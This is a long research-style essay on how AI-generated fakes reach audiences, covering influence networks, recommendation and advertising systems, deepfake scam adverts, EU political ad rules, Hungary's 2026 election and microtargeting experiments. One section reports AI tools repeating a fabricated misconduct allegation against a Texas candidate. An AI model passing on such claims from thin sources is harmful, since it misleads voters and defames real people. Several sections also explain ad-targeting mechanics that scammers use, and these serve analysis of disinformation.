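Likes are a little less misleading than views, though bots supply likes too. Before the 2022 midterms, Twitter gave outside researchers the posts of six fake networks, three linked to China and three to Iran. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, DiResta recalls that her team at the Stanford Internet Observatory and researchers at the Atlantic Council found that the networks had posted 705,864 tweets, 84 per cent of which got no likes. DiResta's rule is that "evidence of effort is not evidence of impact", and she applies it to the farm of 200,000 Chinese accounts that X announced in 2026. Darren Linvill of Clemson University reconstructed some of that farm's activity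 and found that it had essentially no audience.

### The argument from limited attention

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, explain why this should be the normal result. A false story has no effect until somebody sees it, so the relevant measure is consumption. Cheaper production can raise consumption only if misleading material is scarce or if people want more of it than they can find. Simon and colleagues think neither is true. The web is already full of free false stories, most of which go unnoticed, while good journalism is often behind a paywall. Yet the average internet user consumes very few false stories.

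A small, very active group consumes most of the misleading material. Its members have no special access to it, but they differ from other people in their low trust in institutions or strong partisanship. Conspiracy theories are easy to find in every country but more popular in the more corrupt ones, which also suggests that demand matters more than supply. People drawn to misleading material will accept any story that supports the broad narrative, so what already exists easily satisfies them. People's limited time also caps how many items can go viral, even if generative AI produces more of them.

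Simon and colleagues make a similar case about quality. Better fakes would be invisible to most people, who get their news from a handful of mainstream outlets. AI can also improve reliable news, and there is far more of that. They cite an estimate that the appeal of misinformation would have to grow 20 to 100 times as much as the appeal of reliable content to tip the balance. The arithmetic behind such an estimate is simple. Suppose that a share m of what people read is misleading, that reading of reliable material grows by a fraction g, and that reading of misleading material grows by a fraction h. The two gain equally when hm = g(1 − m), or

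h/g = (1 − m)/m

The ratio is 99 if 1 per cent of what people read is misleading and 19 if 5 per cent is.

This is a high standard, because misleading material has to gain as many readers in total as reliable material does, whereas an operator may only want to double the audience for one lie about one candidate. The argument from attention has the same gap. Limited attention restricts how much misleading material a whole society consumes, but one propagandist can still take readers from another, or from unrelated content such as cooking videos. Simon and colleagues also say that their evidence comes mostly from rich democracies with competitive media, and that AI might do more harm elsewhere.

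Simon and Altay returned to the subject after the 2024 elections in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), which concluded that the large effects people had predicted did not happen and that traditional sources of influence overshadowed AI.

### What Twitter users could have seen in 2016

The best test of the claim about a small group of readers comes from a campaign that did not use generative AI. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, studied 1,496 American Twitter users who agreed to share their account names. The polling company YouGov surveyed them in April 2016 and just before the November election, and asked afterwards how they had voted. The researchers collected everything posted or retweeted over eight months by the accounts these users followed, 1.2 billion posts in all, and searched it for posts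 from accounts that Twitter had attributed to the Internet Research Agency.

About 63 per cent of the respondents had at least one such post in their feeds. The same share of the 51 million or so American adults on Twitter would be 32 million people whom the campaign might have reached. But most of them had very few of the posts. In the last month before the election, the average respondent's feed contained about four posts a day from the agency, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. A small group raised that average, as 1 per cent of respondents had 70 per cent of all the exposures and 10 per cent had 98 per cent. The typical respondent had none that month. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many as Democrats or independents, so the campaign mostly reached people who already favoured Donald Trump.

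Eady and colleagues then compared each person's opinions before and after. Respondents had placed themselves, Trump and Hillary Clinton on scales for eight issues, such as a border wall, and for general ideology. People with more Russian posts in their feeds did not move towards Trump's positions or come to see the candidates as further apart. For 17 of the 18 measures, the researchers could rule out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations, a size social scientists usually call small. For voting, they estimated a shift of 0.18 percentage points away from Trump, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.15 points against him to 0.78 points in his favour.

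The study measured what appeared in people's feeds, and nobody knows which posts they read. It was not an experiment, and people choose whom they follow. It left out Facebook, Instagram, images and videos, as well as the hacking of Democrats' emails. About 15 people, one per cent of the sample of 1,496, account for most of the exposure, so the estimates depend heavily on them. The study is strong evidence that few people saw much of the campaign, but weaker evidence about how heavy exposure affects people who aren't already convinced Republicans.

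Eady and colleagues add that the campaign's largest effect may have been to convince Americans that it had worked, since suspicion about the result fed mistrust of elections.

Schroeder and colleagues accept these findings but think they describe an obsolete method. They argue that human labour, blunt messages and slow revision limited the reach of the 2016 campaign, and that language models remove those limits. The Twitter data fit this only in part. One per cent of the Russian accounts produced 89 per cent of the content in respondents' feeds, so the agency already had plenty of accounts that almost nobody saw. By election day, 75 to 80 per cent of exposures came from retweets, mainly by ordinary users whom the respondents followed. More labour would have produced more accounts and posts, but their reach would still have depended largely on ordinary users choosing to share them. Better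 messages and quicker revision might have persuaded more users to do so, but we can't tell from the study.

### Three networks out of 49

Resharing mattered even more on Facebook in 2020, where researchers had Meta's records of who saw what. Appel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections*, studied 49 networks that Meta had removed for hiding who ran them. Thirteen were mainly political, and the other 36 used politics to make money, for instance from clicks on advertisements. Together they reached at least 37 million American adults on Facebook, or 15 per cent of active users, and 3 million on Instagram.

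Three of the 49 networks account for over 70 per cent of those people, while eight reached fewer than a thousand people each on Facebook. Rally Forge, a US marketing firm acting for the conservative group Turning Point USA, ran the largest. Its accounts reached 1.3 million people directly and 13 million through reshares by people outside the network. The second largest, run by a group in Kosovo, reached about 10 million people without skilled fabrication or a large number of accounts. It used a hijacked comedy page and six fake accounts, and copied its material from Fox News.

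Fewer than 6 per cent of the Facebook users who saw the networks' posts reshared them, but that was enough to multiply the audience. Still, among participants in a related survey who came across any of this material in the 41 days before the election, it made up only 0.3 per cent of the political posts they viewed on Facebook. The viewers were older, more conservative and more used to untrustworthy sources than the average user. After allowing for these differences, Appel and colleagues did not find clear links between exposure and people's later beliefs, but they warn that their data can't establish an effect or rule one out. Their data also covered only networks that Meta had caught and kept records of.

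These figures support the sceptics' point about concentration, but they give less support to the idea that reach has to be expensive, since a handful of accounts in Kosovo reached 10 million Americans. It is hard to predict which accounts will reach so many people and which will reach nobody, and this suggests a different use for mass production.

### More attempts, more hits?

If nobody can predict which fake will take off, an operator can make many and wait. Suppose that each has a probability q of reaching a large audience, and that the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is

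1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Operation Overload provides a rough value for q. Oremus and Jiménez (2025), in *A Russian fake news ring was struggling. Then it targeted USAID*, report that 134 of the 135 posts ISD studied in early 2025 largely failed, with bots supplying most of their likes and shares. The other was a video falsely claiming that USAID, the US foreign aid agency, had paid for celebrities to visit Ukraine. Elon Musk reposted it, and ISD says it reached millions. At one success in 135, an operator who made another 135 posts would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one more hit, and one who made 1,350 could expect about ten. At Lakhani's estimate of $1 to $3 a clip, 135 clips would cost no more than $405. Experts told Oremus and Jiménez that the single success had probably justified the campaign for its funders.

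The calculation is fragile because a single success is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one in 5,000 to one in 25. The attempts also aren't independent. Ten versions of a dull story are likely to fail together, and as the growth of Storm-1516 suggested, AI multiplies versions more easily than stories. The USAID video also happened to be about an agency that Musk was already attacking. The six networks that DiResta's team studied made over 5,000 attempts for each of those 135 posts, and their most successful tweet got 31,303 engagements. ISD's *Operation Overload's underwhelming influence and evolving tactics* covers the following quarter, and its title suggests that the operation did not regularly repeat the USAID video's success.

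Recommendation systems are a better reason to expect more content to reach more people. In the 2016 study, a post got into a feed because the user followed the account or followed somebody who retweeted it. TikTok and YouTube choose much of what people see by predicting what will interest them, so a new account can reach strangers without any followers. Tani found little-known channels in Caleb Chan's network of paid actors with audiences that would be large for many newspapers. A video about a supposed celebrity exodus from Zohran Mamdani's New York had more than 474,000 views, and two others had about 250,000 each. Chan's business depends on advertising, so fake views are less useful to it than to a propagandist. The Star reports that several of the AI-generated Trump supporters passed 35,000 followers within months.

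These are the successes that journalists noticed, and nobody has published how views were distributed across all of Chan's videos. A recommendation system also has a limited number of places to fill, so if every operator doubles output, the software chooses from a larger pile. The viewers it finds for a video about a weeping socialist mayor are probably people who already like that sort of thing. Recommendations therefore weaken the claim that finding an audience is hard, but not the claim that attention is limited.

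Appel and colleagues provide some experimental evidence on how feed software affects exposure to the deceptive networks. During the 2020 campaign, researchers randomly assigned consenting Facebook users to different feeds. People whose feeds were chronological or left out reshares saw less content from the networks. But they also used Facebook less, and too few of them saw any network content for the researchers to tell whether the feed changes reduced exposure beyond the effect of using Facebook less.

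### Small effects in close contests

A tiny effect could decide a close election, but if Twitter users voted at the same rate as everyone else, even the upper end of Eady and colleagues' interval, 0.78 points, would not have changed the 2016 result in Wisconsin, which Trump won by 0.77 points. The interval describes only Twitter users, who were about 21 per cent of American adults, and 0.78 per cent of them is 0.16 per cent of the electorate. Each voter who switches from Clinton to Trump changes the margin by two votes, so the margin would move by about a third of a point. Wisconsin was Trump's narrowest win in the comparison Eady and colleagues make, and Clinton needed other states as well.

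The calculation covers one platform and assumes that Wisconsin resembled the rest of the country. A campaign that reached more people, or concentrated on undecided voters in one state, could have a larger effect. It would also have to move votes consistently toward one side, while the opposing campaigns spend far more on the same voters. Close elections are therefore a reason to worry about fakes, but they don't make it likely that any particular fake mattered. When a few thousand votes decide an election, a candidate's bad interview or rain on election day could matter just as much.

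### Open fakes in Taiwan and India

Most of this evidence is American, and all the campaigns above hid something. For *Generative Propaganda* (2025), Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues held 55 interviews in two other democracies about how people used AI. They spoke to 35 people in Taiwan around its election in January 2024 and 37 in India just after its election that June. (Wack and colleagues' paper on DCWeekly has a similar title but is a separate study.) The Taiwanese were "defenders" such as fact-checkers, journalists and officials. The Indians also included "creators" such as political consultants, influencers and advertisers.

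The defenders had expected deceptive attacks on candidates and saw some, but they saw far more content of other kinds. Daepp and colleagues sort AI portrayals of politicians by whether they flatter or attack and whether the maker hides the use of AI.

| | AI use is obvious | AI use is hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering | "Soft fake": a candidate's cloned voice sings | "Auth fake": a candidate approves a speech dubbed into other languages |
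| Attacking | "Deep roast": opponents' faces appear in a Bollywood scene about failure | "Deepfake": an altered speech adds a controversial remark |

Only the last of these fits what the defenders had prepared for. Daepp and colleagues use "deepfake" more narrowly than most writers, for hidden attacks only. Indian creators often made the AI obvious on purpose. The consultant Ritwick Shrivastav described making an image more cartoonish so that nobody would take it for real, because supporters cared about the message, not whether the picture was genuine. If willing readers don't need to be fooled, a more realistic fake gives them nothing extra.

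Some creators also feared arrest or defamation claims. One influencer said that the industry was small and that he would never get work again if he was caught doing something shady. Anonymous trolls and foreign operators don't share these fears.

Social context is the main obstacle to deceiving real people, who judge a video partly by whether it fits what they know. Eve Chiu, who heads the Taiwan FactCheck Center, recognised a fake of an American politician backing a Taiwanese party because real remarks of that kind would have been in every major newspaper. Deceptive fakes mostly appeared in short periods when facts were uncertain, such as border clashes or the media blackout before a vote. More output helps because a troll group that can produce a clip in minutes has a better chance of releasing one during such a period.

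Daepp and colleagues offer an alternative to Simon and colleagues' account, arguing that distribution isn't much of a bottleneck for a determined campaign, which can hire influencers, pay content farms or message voters directly on encrypted apps. But all of these cost money or people's time, so the disagreement is smaller than it seems. Reaching people is still the expensive part, and well-funded campaigns can pay for it. In India, where labour is cheap, operators paid people to post and used AI only to vary the wording, so that fact-checkers and spam filters would not notice a paid campaign.

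The Taiwanese interviews contain a more serious challenge to the sceptics. Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, compared the flood of posts around major events to a denial-of-service attack, which overwhelms a website with requests so that real visitors can't get through. On this view, an operator doesn't need to convince anybody. If attention is limited, as the sceptics assume, worthless posts can do harm by using it up. But people have to see those posts before they can crowd anything out, and in the American data deceptive posts were 0.3 per cent of the political material that exposed users saw. Crowding out is more plausible in a small space, such as the comments under one article or a hashtag in the hour after a false missile alert.

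Daepp and colleagues interviewed experts and professionals, not voters, and did not measure reach. They interviewed no creators in Taiwan, so their picture of open and cheerful use comes mainly from India. People who make political content for a living may also prefer to talk about their harmless work.

### A fake that AI tools repeated

All the routes so far end with somebody looking at a post, but in October 2026 a false claim spread by a different route. On 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas, somebody posted the video in which the false Zyon Lewis accuses James Talarico, the Senate candidate, of misconduct. Jessica Brandt, a former director of the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* that the video had more than 850,000 views in its first day, before X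 suspended the account. Graphika and other researchers linked it to Storm-1516.

The next morning, NewsGuard asked several AI tools whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false claim. So did AI Overview, the summary Google puts above its search results, citing sources that did not mention the allegation. The companies had announced safeguards for the midterms a month earlier.

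The cause was probably what researchers call a data void, a subject on which there is little reliable information yet. An AI tool that looks for an answer finds the accusation and no rebuttal. The tools presumably found the claim by searching the web, because a day is too short for a company to train a new version of its model, though Brandt writes that the models absorbed it. Search engines had the same problem in the previous decade, when they returned Kremlin propaganda on subjects that few others had written about.

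This route avoids most of the limits in the argument from attention. The claim did not have to compete in anyone's feed, no human had to share it, and it arrived as an answer instead of a stranger's post. A tool could repeat a claim from a video that no human had watched, though this video already had a large recorded audience. The route did not require mass production either, because one fake on a subject with little other coverage did what thousands of posts about a well-covered subject might not. A network of AI-written websites could still help to fill such gaps. Brandt thinks Storm-1516 may have benefited by accident.

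Nobody knows how many voters asked these tools the question. Those who did had probably already heard the rumour, so the tools may have spread it to few new people while making it more believable to those trying to check it. Brandt wants chatbots to warn users when their sources are thin, as many search engines do. A data void closes once journalists and fact-checkers publish, but some Texans had already voted by then.

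## How can advertising tools put a fake in front of a chosen group?

Unpaid reach depends heavily on luck. The fake USAID video would probably have drawn little attention, like Operation Overload's other posts, if Elon Musk had not reposted it. An operator can instead pay a platform to show an item to people the operator chooses. Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and TikTok sell this service to almost anyone with an account and a means of payment, and the same tools can promote running shoes or a fake investment fund.

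### How an advertising system finds an audience

The simplest way to choose an audience is by traits. The advertiser picks an age range, sex, region or language from a menu, along with interests that the platform infers from what people do, such as following gardening pages.

An advertiser who knows whom to reach can upload a list of email addresses or phone numbers. The platform turns each entry into a code, looks for accounts whose details produce the same code, and shows the advert to those people. A list might contain a shop's past customers or a political party's members. Platforms require advertisers to have permission to use the data, but they can't easily tell where a list came from.

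A "lookalike" audience extends such a list to similar people who are not on it. Software compares the people on the list with everyone else, identifies what distinguishes them, and ranks the remaining users by resemblance. The advertiser decides how far down the ranking to go. In a country with 50 million users, the closest 1 per cent would be 500,000 people.

All these methods only decide who may see an advert. A delivery algorithm decides who does. Each time somebody opens the app, the platform holds an auction among the adverts that could fill the next space, and on Meta's platforms the highest bid doesn't always win. Roughly, Meta ranks adverts by

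total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that a given person will do what the advertiser wants, such as click or fill in a form. Suppose two adverts are of equal quality. One advertiser bids €20 for a sign-up, and the system predicts a 0.1 per cent chance that a certain user will sign up. The other bids €5, and the predicted chance is 0.6 per cent. Multiplying each bid by its chance makes showing the first advert worth 2 cents and the second 3 cents, so the second wins even though its bid is a quarter of the first.

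Since the predictions come from earlier responses, an advertiser can select a whole country and let the software identify who responds best, such as retired men in small towns. Two campaigns with identical settings can therefore reach different people. *Gender-based discrepancies in the algorithmic delivery of political ads on social media* (2026) examined this effect in more than 110,000 adverts that candidates and parties ran on Facebook and Instagram around the 2024 European elections. *The direct democracy paradox* (2025), a study of Swiss political adverts, cites research that found Meta's algorithm favoured populist parties' adverts. A system that rewards predicted responses could favour them without anyone at Meta intending it.

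### Why many cheap variants suit the system

An advertiser can upload several versions of an advert at once. The system shows each to some people, compares the responses, and moves the budget towards the versions that do best. Uploading more versions is likely to produce a better best one.

If the response rates of different versions are normally distributed around 1 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points, the best of ten versions will average about 1.3 per cent, the best of a hundred 1.5 per cent, and the best of a thousand 1.65 per cent. Because the gains shrink quickly, an advertiser has good reason to make a hundred versions but little reason to make a million. Most advertisers could not make a hundred when each one needed an actor and a camera. At the Google rates quoted earlier, a hundred images cost between $2 and $24.

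Different versions may also do best with different groups. If pensioners respond most to a clip with a doctor and young men respond most to one with a footballer, the algorithm will show each group its own clip. This gives the advertiser a form of tailoring without writing a message for any particular group. The results don't show whether tailored messages persuade better, because the algorithm learns from clicks and sign-ups and cannot observe beliefs.

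Campbell, Plangger and colleagues (2022) foresaw much of this from the advertisers' side in *How Deepfakes and Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape the Advertising Industry*. They imagined a national drugstore chain whose adverts would show each neighbourhood its own shop and staff, with customers who resembled the viewer. The paper is a forecast based on its authors' expertise and conversations with people in the trade. They also predicted more work for advertisers, who would have to study hundreds of small groups, track which adverts each person has seen, and stop the brand from meaning different things to different customers. A fraudster could skip that last task because they have no brand to protect.

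### What €130 bought

Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues also tested advertising in their study of fake accounts. In late 2025 they bought ready-made fake advertising accounts for Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, and prepared one on X themselves. They then paid to promote AI-generated posts. The adverts received 206,234 views and 200 likes for €130, or about €0.63 per thousand views.

On X, €10 bought 156,000 bot views, about 6 cents per thousand. The adverts cost ten times as much per view because the platform shows them to its own users, but they got only one like per thousand views, so most of those users probably scrolled past.

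This price makes the continuous testing that Schroeder and colleagues expect of AI swarms more affordable. The 3,800 views needed for each version of a message in the earlier example would cost about €2.40, so a million tests of two versions each would cost about €4.8 million. Few private operators could pay that, but a thousand tests would cost less than €5,000.

The researchers spent another €121 on fake comments under the same adverts. Instagram got more than three times as many as they had ordered, X about a quarter and YouTube about a fifth. Almost none appeared on Facebook or TikTok. Where the comments do appear, they make it look as if many viewers liked the paid clip.

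All the posts in the test were non-political, so it doesn't show whether a political fake would have got through. The researchers also didn't test whether a fake account can reach a narrow group. Their summary mentions "precisely targeted audiences", but this follows from what advertising systems offer every customer, not from the test. Narrow audiences usually cost more per view, so €0.63 is probably too low a price for them.

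### Deepfake scam adverts

Far more evidence about narrow targeting comes from fraud. The fullest account of fraudsters' advertising is a Reuters investigation of Meta, reprinted in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. According to internal documents, Meta projected in late 2024 that adverts for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10 per cent of that year's revenue, or $16 billion. It also estimated that its platforms showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam adverts a day. A Meta spokesman called the revenue figure "rough and overly-inclusive", saying it counted many legitimate adverts, but declined to give a corrected one. He also said user reports of scam adverts had fallen by 58 per cent in 18 months.

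Meta banned an advertiser only when its software put the probability of fraud at 95 per cent or more. Below that threshold, it charged likely scammers more to win an auction, so they needed a higher bid or a better response rate to win the same space. Meta said tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower revenue afterwards. Such a penalty should drive out the least profitable scams first, while the most lucrative can afford to stay.

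According to the documents, people who click on scam adverts are likely to see more of them. The software finds credulous investors for a fraudster in the same way it finds keen gardeners for a seed company, so the fraudster doesn't need to know in advance who they are.

Reuters' figures cover all scams, with or without AI. Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* looks more closely at deepfakes. The project, which investigates technology companies, searched Meta's public archive of political adverts and identified 63 scam advertisers that had together spent $49 million on more than 150,000 adverts. Only some of the adverts were deepfakes, so these advertisers spent at most $49 million on promoting synthetic media.

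One deepfake showed Donald Trump promising every American $5,000. The advertiser paid between $2,500 and $3,000 to show it to people over 65 in more than 20 states. Other adverts used fakes of Bernie Sanders, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Elizabeth Warren to promote similar payments, so the fraudsters could appeal to viewers on both the left and the right. The project writes that the Trump advert reached an estimated audience of over a million. In Meta's archive, however, the estimated audience is the number of people who fit the advertiser's chosen traits, so fewer people may have seen it.

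An advertiser called Senior Health Daily USA ran 59 identical copies of an advert for a fictitious Medicare spending card. Meta removed more than three quarters of them but let the advertiser keep posting the same advert. The account spent over $1.3 million in all. Meta eventually disabled 35 of the 63 accounts, six only after each had spent more than $1 million. It declined to comment to the project, but told the New York Times that it enforced its rules vigorously and scammers constantly change their tactics.

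Losses are harder to establish than spending. In April 2025 Spanish police arrested a group that had used AI-made adverts showing well-known Spaniards to promote cryptocurrency investments. Finance Magnates reports that algorithms helped the group pick out victims who fitted a profile. Victims lost €19 million in 208 cases, an average of about €91,000 each, and the police had blocked only a little over €100,000.

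The advert is usually only the start of such a fraud. In a separate case, US prosecutors said in March 2025 that the FBI had seized $214 million from the promoters of a Chinese stock scam. Facebook and Instagram adverts had led people into WhatsApp groups, where fraudsters posed as American investment advisers. In Bateman's terms, the fraudsters used a broadcast message to find a few likely victims in a mass audience, then deceived them in private with narrowcast messages.

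Regulators have begun to act against Meta as well as the fraudsters who advertise on it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*, reports that the state also accuses Meta of helping to create the adverts. When a Reuters reporter placed test adverts promising 10 per cent a week, Meta's systems offered to improve them with AI.

On 3 December 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had breached the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Smalley (2026), in *European Commission*, reports that the Commission faulted Meta for not assessing certain tactics, including AI-generated public figures who claim to have profited from bogus investments. According to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026), the Commission found millions of deceptive adverts with billions of views in the EU.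 Meta "firmly" rejected the findings and said it had taken down 159 million scam adverts in the past year.

The maximum fine is 6 per cent of annual revenue, or more than $12 billion on Meta's 2025 figures. According to documents that Reuters saw, Meta was earning about $7 billion a year from the riskiest scam adverts and expected fines of up to $1 billion. Tolerating the adverts has therefore been profitable so far, but a fine near the maximum would exceed a year's income from them.

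### Why fraud took up advertising more visibly than politics

Fraudsters recover their advertising costs from their victims. DFRLab's *Spanish-language ads amplify scams using audio deepfakes of public figures* (2024), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, describes adverts aimed at Spanish speakers in Spain and Latin America, which usually asked for a first "investment" of at least 250 dollars or euros. The Reuters reporter's test adverts appeared in the feeds of more than 20,000 people and prompted dozens of inquiries, or at least one per thousand people. If a thousand views cost €10, far more than in the StratCom test, €250 would buy 25,000 views and bring about 25 inquiries. The fraudster would recover the €250 if one of those 25 people sent the minimum.

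A political operator gets no money back and needs to influence thousands of people to affect even a close election. The delivery algorithm also works better for fraud, because a fraudster can give it data on who left a phone number and it will look for similar people. Ballots are secret, so a propagandist can't give it data on who changed their vote.

Part of the difference comes from what investigators can see. People who lose their savings go to the police, but voters who believe a false story may never learn that it was false. Old political adverts are easier to find, though, because Meta keeps them in its archive for seven years and removes other adverts when they stop running. The Tech Transparency Project could count the 63 advertisers only because their adverts were filed as political.

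Political advertisers in the United States must also show Meta an official identity document and give a US postal address. These requirements may deter foreign propagandists, though they didn't keep out the 63 scam advertisers. Parties with money can usually advertise openly, so they have less need for fakes. Hungary in 2026 was an exception, because the governing party ran many AI-generated attack adverts after platforms had banned all political advertising.

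### What the EU restricts

Platforms set some limits on political targeting. *The regulation of online political micro-targeting in Europe* (2025) recounts that in late 2019 Google restricted election advertisers worldwide to choosing people by age, gender and general location, and Twitter stopped selling political adverts. Twitter reversed its ban after Musk bought the company. National laws often covered broadcasting but not the internet. In Britain, for example, a party can't buy a television advert but can buy one on Facebook.

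The EU's regulation on the transparency and targeting of political advertising has applied in full since 10 October 2025. According to European Commission (2025) guidance, a political advert must carry a label stating its sponsor, the election it concerns, the amount paid and any targeting techniques used. Sponsors from outside the EU may not run political adverts in the three months before a vote.

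The regulation also restricts each of the methods described above when it relies on personal data. *New regulations on transparency and targeting of political advertising*, from Poland's data protection authority UODO, explains that an advertiser must have collected the data from the person concerned, who must have given explicit and separate consent to its use for political advertising. A party therefore can't upload a list it bought. Profiling on sensitive data such as political opinions or ethnic origin is illegal even if software only inferred the data, so an advertiser can't build a lookalike audience from guesses about how people vote. MEMO 98's *[TTPA] Transparency and Targeting of Political Advertising* adds that advertisers may not use data on anyone at least a year under voting age.

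Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop political advertising in the EU because of these rules, and Meta followed in July 2025. Meta cited "significant operational challenges and legal uncertainties", according to Digital Watch's *Meta to pull all political ads in EU*. UTS (2026), an article from the University of Technology Sydney, argues that withdrawing was Meta's choice. An opinion piece for Euronews (2025) complains that the change also hurt think tanks and charities, since Meta's ban covers adverts on social issues.

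The regulation's largest effect so far has come from two companies leaving the market. With the biggest sellers gone, the consent rules are largely untested, and there is no good evidence on whether they would have prevented narrow political targeting.

### Hungary without political adverts

Hungary's parliamentary election on 12 April 2026 was an early test of the withdrawal. Fidesz, the party of then prime minister Viktor Orbán, had relied on paid posts more than any other party in the EU. *Political campaigning on social media in the “post-reality” and post-advertisement era* (2026), by the Budapest think tank Political Capital, calculates that Fidesz and its allies spent €9.2 million on Google and Meta in the first nine months of 2025. This was 87 per cent of all political spending there, which leaves about €1.4 million for everybody else. The ban applied equally to all parties, so Fidesz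 lost far more advertising than its rivals did.

Most of the adverts disappeared, but not all. Lakmusz, a Hungarian fact-checking site, reports in *Despite Meta’s ban, Fidesz candidates successfully posted 162 political ads on Facebook* (2026) that 14 of the party's 106 constituency candidates ran adverts in January. Political Capital counted 457 political adverts on Meta in January and February, 456 of them linked to Fidesz, according to the Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory.

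The National Resistance Movement, a group close to Fidesz, ran 15 versions of an AI-generated phone call in which the opposition leader, Péter Magyar, seemed to talk to Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. It reached hundreds of thousands of people before Meta removed it. A page called "Not Our War" had only a few hundred followers and posted nothing but AI-generated videos meant to frighten people about war. Its 380 adverts helped some of the videos get hundreds of thousands of views.

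The ban also made the remaining adverts harder to study. According to *Fifty Shades of Greenwashing* (2025), Meta identifies political adverts through advertisers' declarations, automated checks and manual reviews. Once the category is closed, advertisers have no reason to declare that an advert is political. Hunyadi, Krekó and colleagues (2025) found political deepfakes running as adverts in categories such as "Business" and "Autos". Liberties, a European civil rights group, concluded that paid influence had moved to less transparent formats. According to a later Liberties report, Hungary had no working authority to enforce the regulation during the official campaign.

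Even so, UTS reports that journalists at Lakmusz thought the withdrawal had done more good than harm because it badly disrupted Fidesz's propaganda. The spending figures support this view, since a few hundred adverts that Meta kept removing can't have replaced a budget of about a million euros a month.

Fidesz lost the election, but the ban may have had little to do with it. Krekó, Demény and colleagues, in *Hungary's 2026 Election*, point to a trusted challenger, a campaign about health care and corruption, and voters tired of government disinformation. In their telephone survey of 1,000 people in March, 73 per cent said they had come across AI-generated content on social media, and 90 per cent thought its use in politics completely unacceptable. The 73 per cent is a rough figure, because the survey did not separate adverts from ordinary posts and people often misjudge whether a video is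 AI-generated.

### Reaching a group without buying adverts

Recommendation feeds use much the same predictions as advertising systems, but the operator doesn't pay and can't name an audience. The operator can only make something that a certain kind of person will watch, in their language and about their worries, and rely on the software to show it to them. For this reason, Fidesz politicians and their allies published large numbers of short Facebook videos after the ban. But publishing more could not make Fidesz's supporters more enthusiastic, and posts by candidates of Tisza, Magyar's party, got twice as many reactions even though those candidates had fewer followers.

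People also sort themselves into groups, so an operator doesn't have to find them. Before the ban took effect, Fidesz began building a private Facebook group called Fight Club, with about 60,000 members, and a network of closed groups, many tied to a single electoral district and run by the local candidate. A post in a district group reaches people whose location and sympathies are known, and outsiders don't see it. But the members were already supporters, and Fidesz needed them to share its posts with everyone else. Political Capital found that the groups increased Fidesz's reach only modestly and that adverts had done much better.

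A phone or message list gives an operator the most control. For the New Hampshire robocall of January 2024, Kramer used a list of likely Democratic voters, so he didn't have to win an ad auction, and no public archive kept a copy of the calls. Investigators could reconstruct them because some recipients complained and some had the message on their voicemail. In February 2024 the FCC confirmed that existing limits on artificial and recorded voices in phone calls also cover AI-generated voices.

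In India's general election that spring, campaigns used the same method openly. Candidates had their own voices cloned for automated calls to voters, which sometimes greeted them by name. Daepp and colleagues class such calls as "auth fakes", but the calls showed that software can address each person on a very long list individually.

An operator can tailor an email's argument to each recipient, as well as its greeting. Gelman and Kyadige demonstrated this for the security company Sophos in *Political Manipulation with Massive AI Model-driven Misinformation and Microtargeting*. They used AI tools to invent five voters with different politics and four fantasy election campaigns, run by elves, dwarves, orcs and demons. A language model then wrote an email from each campaign to each voter, 20 in all. The dwarves stood for mining, trade and lower taxes, but the model told a moderate voter that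 they supported social justice, because that was in the voter's profile. The orcs' email to a progressive voter praised their investment in technology without mentioning that all of it was military.

A campaign that made such a claim in a public advert would risk losing supporters who disliked it. If the campaign sent the claim by email, only people likely to agree would see it, and nobody could easily compare the versions. The demonstration used fictional voters, though, not a real audience. An operator would need accurate profiles of real people, matched to working addresses, and the emails would still have to get past spam filters.

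## Does tailoring a fake to its audience make it work better?

The Sophos emails had no real readers, but researchers have run large experiments on whether tailored messages persuade better than one good message for everyone. Most of these experiments tested AI-written arguments, and the few that used deepfakes were smaller.

### Choosing the audience and rewriting the message

An operator can target a message, tailor it, or do both. Suppose half of an electorate are pensioners and half are students. Among those who watched it, clip A would win over 6 per cent of pensioners and 2 per cent of students. Clip B would win over 1 per cent of pensioners and 5 per cent of students.

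| What the operator does | Share of viewers won over | People won over per 1,000 voters |
|---|---|---|
| Shows everyone a clip picked at random | 3.5% | 35 |
| Shows everyone clip A | 4% | 40 |
| Shows each group its better clip | 5.5% | 55 |
| Shows clip A to pensioners only | 6% | 30 |

Showing clip A only to pensioners persuades more people per view but fewer in total than showing it to everyone, so it suits an operator who pays by the view. Giving each group its own clip persuades the most people. It gains 1.5 points over the best single clip but 2 points over a random one, so an experiment's result depends partly on which comparison the researchers choose. Neither approach would help if every clip had the same effect on everyone.

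Jacobs-Harukawa's *Does Microtargeting Work?* cites a large study in which American presidential campaign adverts had small effects that varied little from person to person or from advert to advert. To find out whether matching adverts to viewers could still help, Jacobs-Harukawa took five real anti-Biden adverts aimed at different audiences, on subjects such as gun rights and veterans. On 28 October 2020, 1,500 people each watched one at random. Software used their answers and nine traits, such as age, race and ideology, to estimate which advert worked best on which kind of person. Within an hour it was choosing adverts for another 900 people.

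The matching worked on the 586 people who identified with neither party and had not yet voted. In this group, those who saw a matched advert were 8.7 percentage points more likely to dislike Biden and 7.1 points less likely to intend to vote for him than those who saw a random one. The matching had no measurable effect on Democrats, Republicans or the sample as a whole.

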